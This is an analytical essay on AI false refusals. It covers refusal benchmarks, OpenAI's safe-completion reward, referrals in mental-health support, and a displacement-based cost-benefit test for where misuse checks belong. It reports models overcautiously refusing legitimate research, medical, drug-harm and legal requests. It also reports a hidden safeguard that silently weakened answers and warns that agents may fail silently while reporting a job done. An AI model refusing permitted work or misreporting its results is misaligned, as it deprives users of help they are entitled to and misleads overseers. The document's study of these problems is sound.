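False refusals more than doubled from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7. The newer model refused no more of the riskiest requests, because the older one already refused them all. The stricter safeguards may block disguised attacks more often, but this test didn't include any.

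Weidener and colleagues rank Grok best because it had the largest gap between the first two columns. That ranking treats every refusal of the riskiest version as correct, but those prompts describe legitimate research. A protein that binds to a toxin, for example, could lead to an antidote. If models should answer such requests, Gemini did better, since it refused nearly all the openly harmful requests and few others. Which requests models should answer is a policy question that can't be settled by the benchmark.

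Almost all of Anthropic's refusals cited safety policy in much the same way, which suggests that they came from a filter rather than the model's own judgement. Anthropic changed Fable 5's biology classifiers in August, after this test, but the changes probably did little for protein designers. Anthropic acknowledged when it announced them that Fable 5 still wasn't usable for professional biology research or drug development.

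### What the tests miss

A model can fail to help without refusing. In tests by Weidener and colleagues, the 19 models together refused 20% of the harmless requests and gave hedged, incomplete or redirected answers to another 18%. A method with a missing step may be worse than a refusal if the researcher doesn't notice the gap, but other partial answers are useful. *DUAL-Bench* (2025), a test for models that handle images, points out that OR-Bench counts an initial refusal followed by constructive help as a refusal. Benchmarks that classify such answers differently can therefore report very different refusal rates for the same behaviour.

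Hand-overs to a weaker model are also easy to miscount, because a test that only checks for an answer would count them as successes. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that after a hand-over, the conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back. The classifiers also check files, search results and stored memories, so text the user didn't write can trigger a hand-over. Customers who use the model through their own software get no hand-over unless they set one up, so a benchmark run that way would record a refusal where an app user would get an answer from the weaker model.

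Some users also pay for false refusals. Anthropic charges for certain requests that it blocks before the model writes anything, including biology requests, so a biologist pays even when the classifier blocks a harmless question. Anthropic says that charging disrupts coordinated attacks and that these categories have its lowest false refusal rates.

The hidden safeguard on Fable 5, which weakened some answers about AI development without the user's knowledge, would have been even harder to measure. Leodex's *Anthropic Reverses Secret Claude Safeguard After AI Community Backlash* reports that Anthropic agreed to make it visible and to pass flagged requests to Opus 4.8. The visible version would flag more harmless requests, but users are probably still better off with it.

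No benchmark counts the questions people have stopped asking. If a virologist stops using a model after a week of refusals, the refusal rate may fall even though the model is no more useful to virologists. A developer could check whether refusals drive people away by comparing how often users return after a refusal with how often similar users return after an answer.

Refusals can also do more harm when software sends the requests. A person can rephrase a question, but Weidener and colleagues note that one refusal can end a multi-step automated research process. Campbell and colleagues warn that a security agent might fail silently, leaving a system exposed while reporting that the job is done.

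### From refusals to partial answers

OpenAI's main attempt to reduce these burdens on legitimate users was a new training method, which it used for GPT-5. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes the method. It judges whether a model's answer would make harm substantially easier, whereas the older training taught the model to judge the user's intent and then either answer or refuse.

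Their example is a question about the electrical current and wiring needed to ignite a small pyrotechnic charge from 25 metres away. OpenAI's older o3 model answered in full when the question sounded like a technical exercise, but refused a blunter version that asked for the same information. GPT-5 withheld the figures even when the question sounded technical, but it pointed to safety standards and offered to draft a list of specifications to request from the manufacturer.

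During training, each answer gets a score from 0 to 1 for safety and another for helpfulness, and the model's reward is

reward = helpfulness × safety

Suppose a full answer scores 1 for helpfulness but only 0.3 for safety, because it contains dangerous details. Its reward is 0.3. A flat refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. A general explanation that scores 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety gets a reward of 0.6, so training favours it over both. A clearly dangerous answer scores 0 for safety, so its reward is 0 however helpful it is.

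To test the method, Yuan and colleagues used it to train one model and trained a second to refuse, with no other differences between them. Human reviewers, who weren't shown OpenAI's policy, compared the two models' answers to prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the new model's answers safe, against 87% for the model trained to refuse. They found the new model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model more helpful in 30%, and rated the rest as ties. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, the two were about equally safe, and the new model scored roughly half a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale.

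When the new kind of model did give an unsafe answer, the answer was usually less dangerous. Among unsafe answers about biology, 14.7% of GPT-5's posed moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. GPT-5 was also newer and more capable than o3, so the training may not explain the whole difference.

The automatic helpfulness scores call for some caution because they cover only answers judged safe. If a licensed fireworks technician got a full answer from o3 but only a checklist from GPT-5, and the grader marked o3's answer unsafe, the average would not reflect the help the technician lost. The human comparison is better evidence because it didn't exclude answers judged unsafe.

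Partial answers work best when only a few details are dangerous and the model can leave them out. They can also suit legal questions, where a model can explain a tenant's options without recommending one. They prevent forged notices less easily, although a model could mark a sample notice "specimen" for a legal-aid group's training course.

Kim and Kim propose a smaller change to how models learn to refuse. They split each refusal in the training data into a stock phrase, such as an apology, and the reason for refusing. Models trained only on the reasons made fewer false refusals and were about as safe. Kim and Kim suggest that the stock phrases teach a model to react to superficial features of a request.

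### Researchers and small organisations

People who test AI safeguards have to attempt what the usage policy forbids, and can lose their accounts for it. Klyman cites a study of seven major developers, none of which gave researchers comprehensive exemptions. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking companies not to enforce their policies disproportionately against such work. Verified access programs have since allowed some restricted uses, but mainly in cybersecurity and biology.

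Those programmes don't obviously fit a charity that advises drug users on avoiding an overdose. Klyman warns that policies against drug-related content can obstruct this work because they make no exception for prohibited content that does more good than harm. Weidener and colleagues cite an older test in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 73% of questions about controlled substances, while a Mistral model tried to answer them all. The test doesn't show how many of those refusals would have affected a charity.

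Small organisations may also struggle to prove who they are. Anthropic's life-sciences programme is for organisations, which could leave out an independent biologist. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* describes a cheaper team subscription that requires a principal investigator at an academic or nonprofit institution. The subscription doesn't loosen any safeguards, but a similar rule for verified access would exclude a two-person biotech company.

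The cybersecurity programme is more open to individuals and small firms. Small organisations are plausibly at a disadvantage, but there are no rejection figures by applicant size to measure it.

### Less-tested languages

Limited evidence suggests that models refuse more often in some languages than in others. In the *HealMed* test, GPT-4o refused none of the medical questions in English, German or Spanish, but 1.5% in Swahili and 2.0% in Zulu. The newer models refused almost nothing overall, so the gap may be closing. It could still be larger for security or biology questions, which models refuse much more often.

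Safeguards can also be weaker in less-tested languages. Copilot, for example, blocked German election questions inconsistently. Klyman cites research in which uncommon dialects helped users get past safeguards. Speakers of such languages could therefore get both more false refusals and less protection. Developers should report both kinds of error for each language, because an average dominated by English would hide them.

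### Does a good referral make up for a refusal?

Defenders of restrictions can reply that a refusal does little harm if the model directs the user to a better source of help. Bean and colleagues' medical trial gives this some support, but its participants had good alternatives to a chatbot. Many people who use a chatbot as a lawyer or therapist do so because they can't get a human one.

Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Single Turn*, studied refusals in mental health support. They surveyed 32 users and 21 mental health professionals in the United States, then interviewed 16 of them. Some referrals helped. One man, who lived ten minutes from a hospital and a crisis centre, was angry when ChatGPT told him to seek help, but later decided it had been right.

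Other users found the advice less useful. One woman avoided the national crisis line because it had checked her location in the past and she feared a police visit. A man who remarked that alcohol made him more tired as he aged found it infantilising to be told to see a doctor when he hadn't asked for medical advice. Another user, who only wanted help, moved from ChatGPT to Gemini after a refusal.

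The professionals generally supported referrals despite these problems, because they thought a chatbot's response to someone in crisis was too unpredictable. Their concern is reasonable, and refusing to handle a crisis isn't necessarily a false refusal. Survey participants also rated the long-term effects of refusals more favourably than the short-term effects. But they were rating mostly negative cases collected from news reports and online forums, so we can't tell from their ratings how refusals usually turn out.

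Tang and colleagues didn't measure what share of people followed a referral, which greatly affects how much users lose when they are refused. Suppose a useful answer is worth 10 points to a user, and the time and trouble of getting equally good help elsewhere takes away 1 point. If 90% of refused users get that help, the average loss is 1.9 points. If only 30% do, it is 7.3. These numbers are invented, but developers could estimate the real share by asking refused users a few days later whether they had contacted anyone and whether it had helped.

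Governments could ask for the same information. California already requires chatbot operators to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services, and to report on how they use their protocols. Counting only referrals would reward operators whose chatbots repeat a phone number, even if no users call it.

The interviews suggest some ways to make referrals more useful. A model could ask what the user meant before refusing, which might have spared the man who mentioned alcohol a refusal. One professional suggested asking which of two crisis services the person would rather use, because choosing may make them more likely to act. Several participants wanted local suggestions. The model should also ask whether the user can get the help it recommends, since a legal-aid office with a three-week wait can't help a tenant whose hearing is on Monday.

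## Should the check sit at the model or at the institution that receives the text?

Refusals burden legitimate users, and determined people often get round them. Perhaps whoever receives the text should check it instead, such as a court clerk, a pharmacist or a police officer who is handed an eviction notice. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, defend restricting some of what models can do. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that the main defences belong outside the model, but the two pairs agree on more than these conclusions suggest.

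### The two arguments

Anderljung and Hazell's case for restricting models goes roughly like this:

1. A person who misuses AI first needs certain capabilities, then does harm by some route, and may later face a response such as prosecution. Society can step in at any of these stages, which they call the Misuse Chain.
2. Almost any intervention against misuse also hinders good uses.
3. Restricting capabilities is often the bluntest option, because people who act later know what the user produced and what they did with it.
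4. Some harms are too severe, or too hard to stop later, to wait for. A chemical attack could happen almost anywhere, for example.
5. Restricting a capability therefore makes sense when later measures aren't enough, the potential harm is high, and the restriction can hit misuse without hitting much else.

Narayanan and Kapoor's case against relying on the model has a similar structure:

1. The model often can't know how someone will use its text, as in the phishing example.
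2. A restriction on the model will therefore block innocent requests, miss harmful ones, or both.
3. The places where attackers use the text are easier to defend. Email scanners, for instance, can stop phishing whether a person or a model wrote it.
4. The main defences against misuse should therefore be outside the model.

Both sides accept that the developer lacks context. They differ mainly over how often a blunt restriction is still worthwhile, and even on that they are fairly close. In a footnote, Narayanan and Kapoor discuss sexual images of real people made without their consent. A model can't tell whether the person consented, so it can only refuse all sexual images of real people or none. They think refusing to generate any nudes is a worthwhile trade-off, but that refusing to write any emails would be hard to justify. Anderljung and Hazell would weigh the trade-off in the same way.

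Each argument has a weak step in these domains. Narayanan and Kapoor assume that somebody downstream can defend against harm. Email has scanners, but a person deciding alone whether chest pain needs an ambulance has no equivalent. Anderljung and Hazell's argument depends on a restriction that can identify misuse, but they warned in 2023 that an image filter might refuse any prompt containing "breast stroke" and still allow one for a horse lying in "a puddle of red liquid". Classifiers have improved a lot since then, but mainly at recognising content, which doesn't help when the misused content is innocuous.

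### How the positions have moved

Anderljung has since put more weight on downstream defences. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), by Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, with Anderljung as senior author, argues that restrictions on models become less practical as training gets cheaper. Training GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic offered the same performance for a tenth of that. The paper argues that society should also avoid, defend against and remedy harmful uses. For AI-made election propaganda, a country could make interference a crime, teach voters about fakes and, in an extreme case, rerun the vote. The paper offers these as illustrations and doesn't claim that any of them would work.

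Narayanan and Kapoor, too, concede in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that training a model to refuse misuse can "create friction against casual threat actors". In their 2026 essay for the same institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they describe restriction as brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint, and estimate that it delays wide access by a few months at most. But they also admit that the American government has done little to build the defences they prefer. This is a serious problem for their position, because those defences can't prevent harm until they are built. Building them requires many agencies and companies to act together, while restricting a developer can take a single order.

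In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner offers a way to combine the two views. The cost of reaching any fixed level of capability falls quickly, so a restriction on that capability can't last, but it can create an "adaptation buffer", a period in which society knows what misuse is coming and can prepare. On this view, a restriction is worth much more if somebody uses the time to prepare. Nearly any model can already write a forged notice, so the buffer for that misuse has run out.

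The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that Narayanan and Kapoor underestimate how fast AI will advance. The project expects AI to start improving itself within two to ten years, after which models' past limits would be a poor guide to what they can do. This objection matters a great deal for biological weapons but less for a court checking whether a cited case exists, since a more capable model can't make a nonexistent case appear in the court's records.

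Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, proposes sorting answers into risk categories and releasing the riskier ones only to users with a verified credential, such as an affiliation with a research institute. The credential would add context that today's safeguards lack, since they mostly guess a user's purpose from the request, and users can lie about their purpose. This would also hinder people who split a dangerous question into many harmless-looking ones, because each part would need the same credential if it fell in the same category.

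The paper reports no experiments, and its title is overstated, because a credential shows who is asking but not why. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that a model would need extensive access to personal data to judge a user's intentions, which would create new security risks. An affiliation check, however, addresses this privacy objection because it needs far less personal data.

### A simple test

Whether to restrict a model in a domain comes down to two quantities:

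harm prevented = prohibited requests × catch rate × (1 − displacement) × harm per case

cost = legitimate requests × false-refusal rate × value per request

The earlier classifier stops 95 of the 100 prohibited requests in a million and wrongly blocks about 5,000 legitimate ones. If 80% of the misuse it blocks goes ahead anyway with another tool, it prevents only 95 × 0.2 = 19 misuses. The restriction is then worthwhile only if one misuse does more harm than blocking about 263 legitimate requests.

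This is a simplified version of Anderljung and Hazell's own formula, which multiplies four ratios:

(misuses ÷ uses) × (harm per misuse ÷ value per use) × (share of misuses caught ÷ share of uses caught) × (effect on a caught misuse ÷ effect on a caught use)

A result above 1 favours the restriction. The last ratio accounts for displacement. Here it is 0.2 ÷ 1, because blocking a request prevents only a fifth of the misuse, but a legitimate user who is blocked loses the full value. The other numbers give the same break-even point of 263.

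The results in the table depend heavily on displacement. In the last two columns, a blocked request has an invented cost of $2 if it causes a few minutes of annoyance and $50 if the person needed the answer before a deadline.

| Displacement | Misuses prevented | Requests blocked per misuse prevented | Break-even harm per misuse, at $2 a request | Break-even harm per misuse, at $50 a request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
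| 0% | 95 | 53 | $105 | $2,630 |
| 50% | 47.5 | 105 | $211 | $5,260 |
| 80% | 19 | 263 | $526 | $13,160 |
| 95% | 4.75 | 1,053 | $2,105 | $52,630 |

With 80% displacement and the lower price, a restriction is worthwhile against any misuse that does more than $526 of harm. A forged notice that puts a family out of its home would easily exceed that, but one misleading campaign leaflet probably wouldn't. At the higher price, it is debatable whether the forged notice does enough harm to justify the restriction. An engineered epidemic would justify it in every case in the table.

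The harm figure should be the average for the misuses that the restriction prevents. An average over all misuse would overstate the benefit if the restriction mostly stops casual users, as in the earlier example.

*The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026) applies a similar test to measured refusal rates. Attaching an image to borderline requests raised three models' refusals of harmless ones by 51, 34 and 23 percentage points, and cut the share of harmful ones they answered by 18, 5 and 6 points. If 1% of requests are harmful, answering a harmful request has to be roughly 280 to 670 times as bad as refusing a harmless one for the extra caution to do more good than harm. The calculation leaves out displacement, which would raise these ratios.

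A developer can improve the result by making the classifier more precise. Anthropic's August changes cut hand-overs of biology requests by about 85%. An equal cut in false refusals would lower the break-even point in the example from 263 to about 39 if the catch rate stayed the same. Displacement is much harder for a developer to change or even measure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the limited evidence on how well safeguards work in real use as a key challenge for policymakers.

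### Who finds a substitute first?

Displacement also tends to rise over time, as better substitutes appear. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models this for a developer deciding whether to release a powerful model's weights. If a group finds an adequate substitute at a steady rate λ per year, the share that has one after t years is

1 − e^(−λt)

Commey's baseline rates are 0.95 per year for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, so attackers wait about 1.05 years on average for a substitute and defenders about 1.43. After one year, 61% of the attackers would have a substitute, and after two years 85%. If those shares are used as the displacement rate, the break-even point in the example rises from 53 at the start to 136 after one year and 352 after two. The rates are assumptions, so only the direction of the change applies to real cases.

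If attackers find substitutes for a restricted model faster than defenders do, the restriction holds defenders back for longer, which defeats its purpose. It still blocks opportunists who won't look for another model. Commey compares four release policies, from controlled access to nearly unrestricted weights, and finds that each is best under some assumptions. Commey's analytical model is therefore more useful as a list of what to measure than as an argument for or against restriction.

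Legitimate users also switch models. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), the founder of a company that routes requests between models said the company's users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of its safeguards. A programmer who can switch in seconds loses little from a refusal, so the value per request in the test should be low. It should be higher for a hospital employee whose employer has approved only one model.

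### Testing the institution

A court has much more information than a model does. It receives the finished filing, the names of the parties and the other side's reply, and switching to another chatbot doesn't get round its check. The misuser has to fool the institution or avoid it, so the calculation changes:

harm prevented = misuses × share that reach the institution in time × catch rate × harm per case

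The restriction on the model prevented 19 out of 100 misuses. An institution that catches 60% of the misuse it receives prevents more if over about 32% of all misuse reaches it in time. Fake citations easily meet this condition, because a citation has to reach the judge to have any effect. Forged eviction notices almost certainly don't, because the forger takes them straight to the tenant or the police.

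An institutional check can fail even if the staff are excellent. Sometimes no institution is involved, as when someone decides at home that a rash can wait. The harm can also come before the check, as it did for the tenants in Brooklyn, who were already out of their home when the marshal's office opened on Monday.

A large volume of submissions can also defeat an institution's check. Anderljung and Hazell describe how a Harvard student used GPT-2, a very weak model by today's standards, to submit 1,001 comments on Idaho's Medicaid programme in 2019. Officials took the comments seriously until the student told them where they had come from. The officials had the finished text and knew its purpose, but apparently had no reason to doubt that 1,001 people had written in. Partly in response, the federal government's comment website later added tests to block automated submissions.

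If a clerk can check 200 filings a week and catches 60% of the bad ones, then at 400 filings a week half go unchecked and the overall catch rate drops to 30%. A court can hire more clerks or use software, but both cost money, and chatbots can increase the number of filings much faster than a court can get a budget approved.

Institutional checks also produce false refusals. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) describes the problem in academic publishing, where journals try to detect AI text and manipulation. Detection creates more work for the people who verify the results. Skilled cheats may also learn to avoid it, so that the false accusations fall on ordinary authors. A court that rejected filings because a detector flagged their style would expose people without lawyers to the same false accusations.

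A restriction on the model burdens its users, while a check at the court burdens taxpayers and everyone waiting for a hearing. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that downstream defences "impose a great cost on the rest of society" and think developers should morally bear some of it, but know of no legal tool that would make them. As a modest start, developers could have their models link every legal citation to its source, which would make the clerk's work easier without stopping anyone from drafting.

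### Which check fits which case

Both pairs of researchers also favor measures that help people deal with misuse afterwards without blocking anything. Anderljung and Hazell suggest that developers log suspicious requests or mark a model's output so that investigators can trace it. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that judging an account after the fact is easier than judging one request, because an analyst can examine hundreds of requests alongside evidence of an actual attack. A court that receives a forged notice could report it to the developer, which could then look for the account that produced it. This works only if the developer hosts the model and has kept the records.

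The conditions that favour each measure are as follows:

| Measure | Conditions that favour it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Bar | Almost nobody has a legitimate need, the request itself reveals the danger, and later defences are weak | Instructions for making a nerve agent |
| Gate | The same request can be safe or dangerous, a credential helps to tell which, and most legitimate users have one | Advanced virology |
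| Institutional check | The text has no effect until the institution accepts it, and the institution can keep up with the volume | Citations in a court filing |
| Combination | Some misuse never reaches the institution, but refusals deter casual users and records help to trace others | Forged notices |
| No restriction, but better answers | Many people need the answer, and no institution reviews it before they act | Questions about symptoms |

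Displacement matters most for a bar or a gate. If good substitutes are easy to find, either one is justified only when each misuse does very large harm. An exception is content that is harmful whatever anyone does with it, such as sexual images of children. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that models should refuse to produce it. This restriction blocks no legitimate requests, so it is worthwhile even if it prevents only a few cases.

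### Where to check the eviction requests

Requests to explain eviction law need no restriction. Thousands of tenants and landlords have good reason to ask, and the way to fix wrong explanations is to make the model more accurate.

Advice to an individual tenant is harder to check because no institution reviews it before the tenant pays, settles or fights, which leaves the model as the last place to catch a mistake. But requiring a lawyer's approval would keep most tenants from getting the advice, so the developer should concentrate on getting the model to ask about deadlines and money and to refer the tenant to legal aid. A business that sells such advice can hire a lawyer, and the state's licensing authority is better placed than the developer to find out whether it has.

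The tenant's draft answer goes to the court, so the court should check it. Software can flag an invented case at filing, but it won't detect that the tenant left out the broken boiler. A court form that lists common defences could prompt the tenant to mention the boiler, whichever chatbot wrote the draft.

In the earlier example of the forged notice, 10 of 10,000 requests about evictions were for forgeries. The classifier caught nine of them and wrongly blocked about 100 other requests. If 80% of the blocked forgers get a notice elsewhere, the classifier prevents 1.8 forgeries, or one for every 56 legitimate requests it blocks. If 95% do, it prevents one for every 222. A wrongful eviction is surely worse than 56 people failing to get a sample notice, and probably worse than 222, so refusing obvious requests for forgeries seems worthwhile even if most forgers go elsewhere.

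That conclusion depends on who the 100 people are. If some are tenants who pasted in a suspicious notice to ask whether it is real, the classifier is blocking the forger's victims. The developer should therefore make the model refuse to write such notices but still examine them when asked. The marshals still need a look-up service that works at weekends, because forgers also make notices by other means.
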